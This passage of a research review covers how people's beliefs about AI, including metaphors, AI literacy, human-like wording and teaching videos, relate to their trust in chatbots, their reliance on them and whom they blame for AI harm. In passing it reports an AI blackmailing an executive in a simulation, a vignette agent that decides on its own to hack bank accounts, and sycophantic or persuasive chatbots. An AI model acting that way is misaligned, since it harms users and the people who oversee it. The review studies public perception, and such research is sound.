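Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict each person's trust score from other facts about them, adding the facts in three steps. With only demographics, the date and how much AI people used, they explained 12% of the variance in trust. The 20 metaphor types added 3 percentage points. The scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added another 6, for a total of 21%. (For willingness to use AI in future, the total was 18%.)

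Explained variance, the share of the differences between people that a prediction accounts for, is measured in squared units, so it makes the improvement look larger than it is on the trust scale itself. Suppose trust scores have a standard deviation of one point. Guessing the average for everybody gives a typical error of 1.00. Knowing people's demographics and AI use reduces it to 0.94, and knowing their metaphors as well reduces it to 0.89. The full prediction correlates with actual trust at about 0.46. A person's single sentence about AI therefore helps predict their trust about as much as their age, gender, ethnicity and AI use do, but most of the difference between people remains unexplained.

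The order of the steps also matters. If heavy users are both more trusting and more likely to call AI an assistant, the overlap counts toward use because use was entered first. The 9 points for the metaphors exclude that overlap.

The table shows how many points higher or lower trust was on the five-point scale for some of the types, after the researchers adjusted for the other variables in the full model.

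| Metaphor | Share of metaphors | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|
| God | 1% | +0.16 |
| Brain | 10% | +0.15 |
| Library | 5% | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Tool | 10% | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Genie | 4% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Search engine | 9% | −0.10 |
| Mirror | 4% | −0.17 |
| Synthesizer | 3% | −0.22 |
| Thief | 0.5% | −0.60 |

People who chose "thief" as their metaphor for AI trusted it much less than others did. Since a thief is a person with intentions, asking only whether AI seems human is too crude to explain trust. The god and brain metaphors were associated with higher trust, and both suggest a mind that knows or reasons more than one that feels. Some participants who chose the god metaphor were frightened of AI, and one called it the biggest threat to our existence besides nuclear proliferation. Yet the group as a whole trusted AI slightly more than the statistical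 model would otherwise predict, which suggests that people can find a system both superhuman and trustworthy.

"Mirror" and "synthesizer" are more accurate descriptions of what a language model does than most of the other types, and both are correlated with lower trust. This fits the prediction that people who believe a chatbot works by predicting words will distrust its factual claims. But the "mirror" type also includes people who said that AI reflects the worst of humanity, which is a complaint rather than a theory of how AI works.

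Some of the metaphors in the study express attitudes toward AI more than beliefs about how it works. "Job stealing" counts as a metaphor of the "thief" type, although it hardly describes a mechanism, and "AI is like a trusted professor because it always has the right answer" already expresses trust. When the people who gave these answers go on to rate AI as safe or unsafe, the researchers are partly measuring the same attitude twice. This objection applies especially to warmth and competence, the strongest predictors after use, because a person who likes AI will choose a nicer comparison.

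### Intelligence, feeling and advice

Cheng and colleagues measured only stated trust. Colombatto and colleagues, whose 410 participants rated ChatGPT's mental abilities, also measured reliance. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, so the researchers could control its accuracy. It was right 62% of the time, no better than participants' own first answers. When the advice differed from their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve.

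The researchers estimate that people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 25 points higher on the 100-point scale (one standard deviation) took its advice in about 8 more of every 100 disagreements. People who rated it higher on experience took its advice slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs of accuracy, and may see an emotional machine as volatile or biased.

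Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more (r = −0.10). The researchers calculated that their data were about 50 times more likely if seeing consciousness in ChatGPT had no link with advice-taking than if it had a positive one.

The results also help explain why warmth predicts trust so strongly in the metaphor study. De Duro and colleagues found two closely related components in their trust questionnaire, closeness to the system and reliance on it. A quiz about populations tests only reliance, and only on a purely factual matter. Colombatto and colleagues accept that the capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice on relationships or mental health, which their study did not cover.

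### People who know less about AI want it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured how much people know about AI instead of which picture of it they hold. They define AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, which they mostly tested with quizzes of 17 or 25 questions, and receptivity as a person's inclination to use AI. Before reporting their results, they asked four groups to guess them. Most people in each group expected those who know more about AI to be more inclined to use it, as did all 36 executives surveyed at a large insurance company.

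The data pointed the other way in six studies and partly in a seventh. The correlations below follow from the published test statistics.

| Who took part | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four favorable statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
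| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | The same four favorable statements | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 1,006 consumers | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Depends on the task |

The largest figure is the least informative about lay beliefs because it compares countries using a measure of literacy that counts things like AI job titles and programming activity. This measure reflects the size of a country's AI industry more than what ordinary citizens know.

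The study of 1,000 online participants comes closest to testing trust, because one of its four statements was that the participant trusted companies using AI as much as other companies. The link there is tiny. Together, the studies are better evidence that people who know less about AI are more eager to hand tasks to it than that they trust it more.

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more interested in using it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a machine without feelings could write a poem may be astonished when one does, and want to try it. The researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those who scored lower on the quiz agreed more and reported more awe, and these differences statistically accounted for part of their greater interest.

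Among the same 1,000 participants, people with lower scores were also more worried that AI will turn against humans or make them obsolete (r = −0.11), and they thought it less capable (r = 0.15). Someone can therefore want to use AI while fearing it and doubting its abilities, which a single question about "attitudes to AI" would hide.

The study of ten tasks gives the best support for the explanation. Claude, the AI model, wrote pairs of tasks from the same field, one that seems to need human qualities and one that doesn't, such as writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts for a news outlet. Participants saw only one kind. People who knew less about AI were again keener on it for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, while people who knew more were keener on it for the others.

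The metaphor study fits less well with this account, in which seeing AI as magical makes people want it. Participants who called AI a genie or a wizard were slightly less willing to use it, and no more trusting. One reason could be that genies in stories grant wishes with bad consequences, as some participants said. Another could be that the estimates were already adjusted for warmth and competence, which may account for much of the appeal of magic.

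A low quiz score also doesn't show what a person believes instead of the correct answer. Of two people with the same low score, one might hold the database belief and the other the human-like-mind belief. The quizzes also covered best practice and regulation, which have little to do with how AI works.

### A challenge to the literacy finding

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the data from the 401 online workers. The original researchers had averaged how often people used image generators, productivity tools, website designers, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Inouzhe Valdes separated the writing assistants from the rest.

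The link was strong for the other four types of tool, where each standard deviation of extra literacy multiplied the odds of ever having used one by 0.68. For writing assistants the figure was 0.94, which is indistinguishable from no effect. That result became significant with the statistical adjustments Tully and colleagues had used, so Inouzhe Valdes doesn't claim that there is no link. He concludes that the data mainly show that people who know less have tried a wider range of less familiar AI products.

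This matters for chatbots, because the evidence is weakest for the tool people know best. Careless answering may also explain the results for the other four tools, each of which 65% to 78% of respondents had never used. A respondent who clicks through a survey without reading would fail the quiz and also claim to use website designers and sleep apps, which would produce the same pattern. Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed a simple attention check, but some careless respondents may have passed it.

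The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies, and it was not preregistered. Some evidence on chatbots is consistent with the original claim. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed and interviewed university students and found that those who better understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT less, while frequent users trusted it more. The link between understanding and lower trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

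### The missing test of the database belief

Commentators on the Searchlight survey, such as Punya Mishra, suspect that the database belief makes people trust chatbots too much. No published study appears to have tested this idea by measuring the belief and trust in the same people.

The closest evidence is weak and doesn't clearly support the assumption that seeing AI as a database raises trust. In the metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues, people who compared AI to a search engine trusted it slightly less than the statistical model otherwise predicted, and those who compared it to a library trusted it about as much as predicted. But the model had already adjusted for perceived competence, and if the database belief raises trust, it probably does so by making the system seem reliable. Without that adjustment, the library metaphor was associated with higher trust. On the quiz by Rismanchian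 and colleagues, undergraduates who mixed database and human-like explanations had the highest expectations of chatbots. This is also consistent with the assumption, but it's unclear which kind of explanation was responsible.

A proper test would ask people how they think a chatbot that cannot search the web works, and how much they trust it for several kinds of answer. People who picture a database should trust it more on the population of Colombia than on whether to leave a partner. The test is whether this gap is wider among them than among other people, because the British survey found a gap across its whole sample, and people who think chatbots are intelligent but unfeeling should show one too. Searchlight's public dataset would allow at least a rough first check.

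### Which came first?

Even a strong correlation between how people picture AI and how much they trust it would not show that the picture produced the trust, because people's experiences or feelings may have shaped the picture. Someone who gives their emails to ChatGPT every day may call it an assistant because that is how they use it. Someone who has lost work to an image generator may call AI a thief because they are angry.

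Some evidence suggests that using AI changes how people see it and how much they trust it. In the metaphor study, how much people used AI was the strongest predictor of trust, and warm, human-like metaphors became more common as chatbots spread. Colombatto and colleagues found that more frequent users of companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT, while use of ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. The companion app finding may arise because people who already see minds in machines are more likely to download such apps. The paper also cites an experiment in which reading three answers from ChatGPT led people to credit it with more mental abilities.

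Researchers can't tell from a survey taken at one moment whether they should adjust for AI use. If use shapes both people's picture of AI and their trust in it, the adjustment is right. If the picture leads people to use AI and use then builds trust, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. Asking for a metaphor first adds another difficulty, since a person who has just called AI a thief may feel bound to rate it as unsafe.

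Two findings count against the simplest form of reverse causation. Colombatto and colleagues randomly varied whether people took the quiz before or after they rated ChatGPT's abilities. If following the advice had made ChatGPT seem more intelligent, those who took the quiz first would have rated it higher, but the averages were nearly the same (60 and 58). The experiment involved only a few minutes of contact, so it can't rule out an effect of months of use. For the literacy findings, reverse causation should produce the opposite correlation, because using AI ought to teach people something about it. Frequent users did know more in the study by Rismanchian and colleagues, but Tully and colleagues found that they knew less. If use does teach people about AI, the true link between ignorance and interest may be stronger than the one Tully and colleagues measured.

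Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot show cause, and they propose following the same people over time. Researchers could then see whether, among people who start out trusting AI equally, those who think of it as a friend later trust it more than those who think of it as a search engine. Something else that happened in the meantime could still explain the difference, so other researchers have randomly assigned people to different descriptions of AI. One such experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, included a test of reliance on factual answers. In another, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), explaining the mechanism had no significant effect on trust in LLMs for health information.

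## Experiments that change how AI is described

Researchers can test whether people's beliefs about how AI works affect their trust in it by describing the same system differently to randomly assigned groups. If trust is the same in every group, the descriptions may have changed people's beliefs without changing their trust, which would suggest that those beliefs have little effect on trust. Or the descriptions may not have changed the beliefs, in which case the experiment did not test whether beliefs affect trust.

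### Machine, tool or companion

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen and colleagues measured both how people pictured LLMs and how much they trusted them. In November 2024 they recruited 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos about LLMs, or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three shared the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how LLMs learn from data, but differed in one section. In that section, the machine video explained how an LLM generates text, the tool video covered the tasks LLMs suit, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions. Chen and colleagues based these three descriptions on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can explain a complex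 system by its physical workings, by what it is for, or by treating it as an agent with aims.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities. The average rating was 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. Companion viewers gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Almost nobody thought LLMs had bodily capacities. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard.

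Viewers of the companion video gave the lowest average rating for trust in LLM output, 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for viewers of the tool video. Judging from the confidence intervals, the difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. The other two groups fell in between. Making LLMs seem more like minds therefore did not visibly increase trust, at least in their output in general.

The machine video comes closest to testing the word-prediction belief. Its viewers' trust did not differ reliably from that of people who saw no video, but they felt more positive about LLMs (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). This is surprising if, as Tully and colleagues argue, AI appeals to people who know little about it because it seems magical to them. But the only beliefs about LLMs that Chen and colleagues asked about were beliefs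 about mental capacities. They did not check whether viewers had stopped thinking of an LLM as a database, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing people's beliefs about how LLMs work would change their trust.

### A chatbot with a motive

An earlier experiment had a larger effect on trust. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, asked 310 people to talk for about half an hour with a mental health support chatbot. They told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Within each group, half talked to a program based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and half to a version of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules.

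According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who were told that a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it was neutral, but only 44% of those told that it was malicious. People who were told that it was caring rated its advice more highly than the other groups did, although the chatbots were the same. The descriptions had more effect on people who talked to GPT-3 than on those who talked to ELIZA.

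People who thought the chatbot cared also wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly in return, so the gap between the groups widened as they talked. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been a reasonable response to a better conversation. Because a chatbot bases its replies on what the user writes, a user's belief about it can partly come true.

This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of beliefs about how AI works, because the descriptions covered only the chatbot's motives. They were also very close to the outcome, since telling people that a chatbot will try to deceive them is telling them not to trust it. The published abstract also compares people by the motive they saw in the chatbot, which was not randomly assigned. People who are trusting by nature may have been more likely to believe that the chatbot cared.

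### Human-like words and a human-like voice

Critics of the way companies and journalists write about AI often object to words such as "thinks" and "decides", arguing that they lead people to overrate these systems. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this on 954 people with eight pairs of fictional products. In each pair, participants read about one product in human-like language and the other in plain language, with the wording assigned at random, and chose which product they would trust more.

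The researchers used four types of human-like wording, which described the products as thinking (knowing and deciding), acting (collecting and choosing), having biological features (neurons), or communicating (telling users things). They ran the study twice and gave each pair a different type of wording the second time.

Overall, people chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The table shows that the results for some pairs were further from 50%.

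| Product pair | Wording in study 1 | Chose human-like description | Wording in study 2 | Chose human-like description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Thinking | 57% | Acting | 54% |
| Personal assistants | Thinking | 56% | Acting | 56% |
| Drones | Acting | 43% | Biology | 50% |
| AI tutors | Communicating | 52% | Thinking | 47% |

Words about thinking seemed to increase trust in study 1 but had no effect for the tutors in study 2. Participants slightly preferred recommendation systems and assistants whatever the wording. With so many comparisons, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Participants' comments suggest that they were mostly judging the products rather than the wording. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Since everyone had to pick one product, a person who distrusted both still counted as trusting one.

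Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and a wider set of questions. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans without a computing background seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. They had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think", and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including one about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning about the technology, and one about a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed an executive. The final sample was 815 people, excluding those who failed a reading test.

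Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared the changes on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, and whether its effect on society is good. None was a direct rating of trust. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With the two technologies combined, the Bayes factors favored no effect of wording on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

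After reading the articles about danger, people were more negative about AI's effect on society and less sure that testing can make AI safe. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if the articles had shifted people's opinions than if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were 37 times more probable. The articles did not clearly change views on losing control of AI, although they described this danger. Only 97 people read them, and the questions about control differed before and after, which would make a small change harder to detect. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, a weakness shared by most of Ranney and Clark's experiments on global warming.

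The contrast between the two results suggests that what a text says matters more than whether it uses words like "think". This may explain why Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about AI's mind and Hou and colleagues did not. The companion video spent a whole section presenting LLMs as having intentions, while Hou and colleagues changed phrases that readers may have long stopped noticing. A writing task supports this explanation. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and those who read the human-like articles about LLMs did not start to use more human-like language than those who read the plain ones. The edited wording probably never changed their picture of AI, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a changed picture would have mattered.

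In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults, aged 18 to 90, use a simulated LLM that called itself either "I" or "the system". Some only read its answers, while others also heard them spoken. Those who heard the answers saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" made people rate the information as more accurate and less risky in only one of the contexts tested.

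Cohn and colleagues assigned the voice at random, so it must have caused at least some of the difference. The Elon University survey of LLM users could not establish causation. It is less certain whether people thought the information was more accurate because the system seemed human, since they may also have found spoken answers easier to follow.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to compare 1,530 adults from four generations. The voice had much the same effect on every generation, and "I" again had no general effect. Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human-like than older people did, trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. Baby boomers were more likely to say they would check answers about medication and illness, while Generation Z was more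 likely to say this about cooking. These American results may not hold elsewhere. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that human-like design made people see AI as more human, but that its effects on engagement and trust differed around the world.

### Lessons on how a chatbot works

Teaching people how LLMs work is a more direct way to test the effect of beliefs about mechanism than describing an LLM's character. There is little evidence so far, and the health information experiment mentioned earlier found no significant effect on trust.

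In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high school students a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next token, describing its limitations and offering tips. Another 17 read only a short general introduction. All of them then solved eight math puzzles and could use ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

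Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% (d = 0.78). Since half the answers were right, the lesson group misjudged ChatGPT's advice on 43% of the puzzles and the other group on 37.5%. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This makes sense, because knowing that a chatbot predicts tokens doesn't help anyone identify which of its answers are wrong.

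The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. Puppart and Aru would have needed about 250 students per group to detect a true effect of the size they saw on wrong answers (d = 0.25). They also excluded five students for skimming the lesson, which may have removed careless readers from only one group.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a game in which the player acts as an LLM in training. Players first predict tokens, then imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable replies would earn the higher reward. A wrong choice raises the player's penalty, as it would for a network. In December 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then met an AI agent that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, to hand over money for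 no stated reason, or to book a particular hotel.

Players rated their own knowledge of AI higher than viewers of the video did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale, but it also fell among the viewers, from 4.91 to 4.54, and the two drops did not differ reliably. Fan and colleagues suggest that this was because both the game and the video discussed AI's limitations. Without a group that neither played the game nor watched the video, it's impossible to know how far trust would have fallen anyway.

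The players were nevertheless harder to persuade. Their odds of paying or of booking the promoted hotel were 42% lower (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%), though the interval only just excludes no effect. The game also included examples of manipulation and showed how LLMs use emotional appeals, so players may have resisted because they recognized the tricks rather than because they understood training. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a version of the game that teaches how LLMs are trained without mentioning persuasion.

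Teaching people when not to use a chatbot produced the clearest change in their intentions. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* tested two lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions, an animation and a set of images, with Australian adults who had no university education. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask it higher-risk questions was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in a group that saw neither. The difference between the animation and no lesson is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Neither lesson affected intentions to ask lower-risk questions.

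The film on the risks of asking a chatbot about health discouraged only the risky use, as a good lesson should. But participants who had just watched it knew which answer the researchers hoped for, and the researchers asked about their intentions, not what they did the next time a symptom worried them.

### Stated trust and behavior

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 people to see whether their videos also affected reliance. Participants watched one of the same videos or none, and answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM named Theta. A typical question was whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that diving there is possible and then that the authorities have banned it.

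The companion video again made people see more of a mind in LLMs, but this time the four groups relied on Theta about equally. They gave the same answer as Theta on between 74% and 77% of the questions.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. The companion video originally raised ratings of cognitive capacities by about half a point out of seven. Colombatto and colleagues linked a difference in perceived intelligence roughly three times as large, once the scales are matched, to following advice in 8 more of every 100 disagreements. If seeing more intelligence causes people to follow advice, the video should have changed about 3 answers in every 100 disagreements, which is less than each group's margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

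The machine video did affect how people dealt with contradictions. Across all four groups, participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Among viewers of the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. These viewers were no more distrustful overall, but they paid more attention to a visible sign of unreliability, which is a better result than the blanket suspicion among the Estonian students. The video didn't protect them from wrong answers that sounded consistent, and participants in general agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong.

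*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flattered users and took their side. The labels changed how objective and trustworthy the chatbot seemed to participants. They did not change its influence on how far participants felt in the right in a conflict with someone else, or on whether they thought they should apologize. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found a difference in behavior but no reliable difference in trust. Questionnaire ratings of trust are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

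Warnings have worked better against open attempts at persuasion than against flattery. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning, shown to some participants before they talked to an LLM that tried to change their political views, helped protect them from being persuaded. People who have been told that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can discount its arguments, whereas people it flatters may simply agree with it.

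### One session and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and a few pages of carefully chosen wording are a small addition to participants' years of experience with AI. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 89% had used a chatbot. Hou and colleagues point out that human-like language could still have an effect if people met it every day, and that small shifts could matter across a whole population. The effects of lessons can also fade. The gains from Ranney and Clark's short lessons on global warming shrank by about a third within weeks, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues questioned their participants again.

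Chen and colleagues' two samples give a rough idea of how beliefs change outside the laboratory. Among the ten capacities that both samples rated, the average rating for the cognitive ones fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025. Using a chatbot may be one reason. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already answered the questions with Theta's help rated LLMs' cognitive capacities lower (5.41) than those who hadn't (5.83). Seeing an LLM contradict itself seems to have undone part of the video's effect. But the researchers screened the two samples differently, by knowledge of AI in 2024 and by use of LLMs in 2025, so the change may partly reflect who took part.

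Contact with a more polished chatbot can have the opposite effect. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to look for problematic or unfair answers from a chatbot. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it most at the start were the least likely to report one.

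Failing to find faults in a chatbot is a reason to trust it more only if the test was a good one. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes users whose trust rose after they checked for obvious faults, such as political favoritism or instructions for illegal acts, and missed subtler biases. A professional tone, quick replies and links to sources also reassured them. Tolsdorf and colleagues think trust rose partly because of a belief about how chatbots work, as users tended to treat the answers as deliberate and reasoned rather than as the product of probabilities. They did not test this explanation by changing the belief. They also had no comparison group that chatted about everyday matters without looking for problems, which would show whether trust rose because of the search or just the time spent with a fluent chatbot.

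## Vignette experiments on who is blamed when AI causes harm

In most experiments so far, making an AI system seem more like a mind has little effect on how much people trust it, but a clearer effect on blame. People usually blame an AI more for the harm it causes when a story describes it as having more of a mind or more freedom to act. Researchers are less sure whether people then blame the company behind it less. This matters in practice because an AI system cannot pay damages.

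In a typical vignette experiment on blame, participants read a story in which an AI harms someone and other people or organizations also play a part, such as the user who gave the AI its task, the programmer who built it or the company that sold it. Versions of the story often differ in how much of a mind the AI seems to have or whether it chose the harmful act itself. Some researchers ask participants to rate each party's blame separately, for example from 1 to 7, and others ask them to divide 100 points among the parties.

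Several of these researchers draw on the Path Model of Blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed in 2014. In this model, people first work out who or what caused the harm and whether the act was intentional. If it wasn't, they ask whether each party should and could have prevented the harm. People can therefore blame an AI either because it seems to have meant harm or because it seems to have been able to avoid it.

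### When the AI seems to have a mind

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies from early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In Study 1, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as one in which a photo app labeled a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, make intentional decisions and feel emotions, and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, they assigned the AI 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility.

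That was only a correlation, so Joo then varied the AI's apparent mind. In Study 2, some of the 163 participants read about an AI that ranked hospital staff for vaccination and was described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and hiking and had a dog. Others read about the same system without the biography. The biography raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7, and it raised blame on the AI by 0.66 points on a separate seven-point scale. In Study 3, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They gave the AI a larger share of the responsibility when it was described as Tony, a guitar player who could "make intentional decisions", than when it had no such description (d = 0.35).

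The evidence from Study 3 is weaker than it looks. Joo used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.04. The usual two-sided test would not have reached the conventional 0.05 threshold. The story also strongly implied that Tony had acted on purpose.

Mens rea, or guilty mind, is the legal term for the mental states that make a person culpable, such as recklessness. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute such states to machines. The 513 participants read about a human, a company or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked serious harm. They attributed similar levels of recklessness and desire to do harm to all three, and blamed them to a fairly similar degree.

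*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports a further experiment, with 347 Americans, that varied a robot's mental abilities. The robot, Jarvis, manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version has concepts of potatoes and dollars, for example, but not of pollution or human health. A more advanced version has these concepts and can form hypotheses about what people are thinking. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. People blamed the simplest version much less than the other two, but they blamed the most advanced version no more than the one without emotions.

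A label alone can sometimes change how much people blame a machine for an accident. Dawtry and Callan, in *Hazardous machinery* (2024), described accidents such as one in which a metal rod pierced a factory worker's shoulder. They called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine" and kept the rest of the story the same. In two studies with about 145 people each, participants blamed the robot more, by 0.29 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also attributed slightly more agency to the robot, but almost no capacity for feeling to either.

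The studies differ on whether blame is linked more to perceived feeling or to perceived agency. In Joo's Study 1, the link with feeling was stronger, while Dawtry and Callan found a link only with agency. The different vignettes may explain this. Nobody thought Dawtry and Callan's factory equipment had feelings, so feelings could not explain why people blamed some of it more.

How much an AI seems to have a mind only partly explains how much people blame it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. One measure, moral agency, combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person with how much it would deserve to be held responsible. A Tesla with self-driving software scored highest among the AI systems, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the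 same as a cat, and a Roomba vacuum scored 23. An adult human scored 94, and a corporation scored well above every AI.

Across the 14 systems, people who saw more of a mind in an AI also gave it more moral agency, but the systems ranked differently on the two measures. People thought Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, was the best at planning, yet gave it fairly little moral agency. One reason could be that Cicero, unlike a car, can't kill anyone.

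### An AI agent that robs a bank

Older vignettes are mostly about robots and simple programs. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story about a general-purpose AI agent that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. They varied how much of the plan came from the AI, and about 160 British and American participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100.

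| What happened | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asked for money quickly, and the AI decided to hack the bank | 74 | 50 |
| Brown mentioned his political plans, and the AI decided to seek money and to hack the bank | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but choosing the goal as well did not add to the blame. The fall in blame on the user, Brown, is not good evidence that the AI served as a scapegoat, because he acted differently in each version, and people would blame him less for a vague request than for ordering a crime.

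The next experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the human 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. When the human had made the vague request and the AI had committed the crime, the human got 50. Participants therefore blamed a user who prompted an AI more than an AI that prompted a person, which suggests that they expect users to keep some control over what their tools do.

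### Does the company get off lightly?

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave first-round Covid vaccinations to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. The hospital's leaders apologized and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo opens with this case because it shows how an organization could use AI as a scapegoat. If people accept the excuse, a company could escape blame by making its product seem more human.

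Joo found some support for this worry. In Study 1, the company's share of responsibility fell by 2.95 percentage points for each extra point of perceived mind in the AI. In Study 3, the company got a smaller share when the AI was Tony (d = −0.34), although this also depended on a one-sided test. But in Study 2, where people rated each party separately, the biography had no significant effect on blame for the company, the programmer or the government. If anything, these parties received slightly more blame when the AI seemed to have a mind.

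Studies 1 and 3 asked people to divide 100 points, so giving more to the AI meant giving less to someone else. The invented numbers below show how this can mislead, assuming that a person rates each party's blame from 0 to 10 and then converts the ratings into shares.

| | Rating when the AI seems like a tool | Share | Rating when the AI seems to have a mind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 10% | 4 | 29% |
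| Programmer | 3 | 30% | 3 | 21% |
| Company | 6 | 60% | 7 | 50% |
| Total | 10 | 100% | 14 | 100% |

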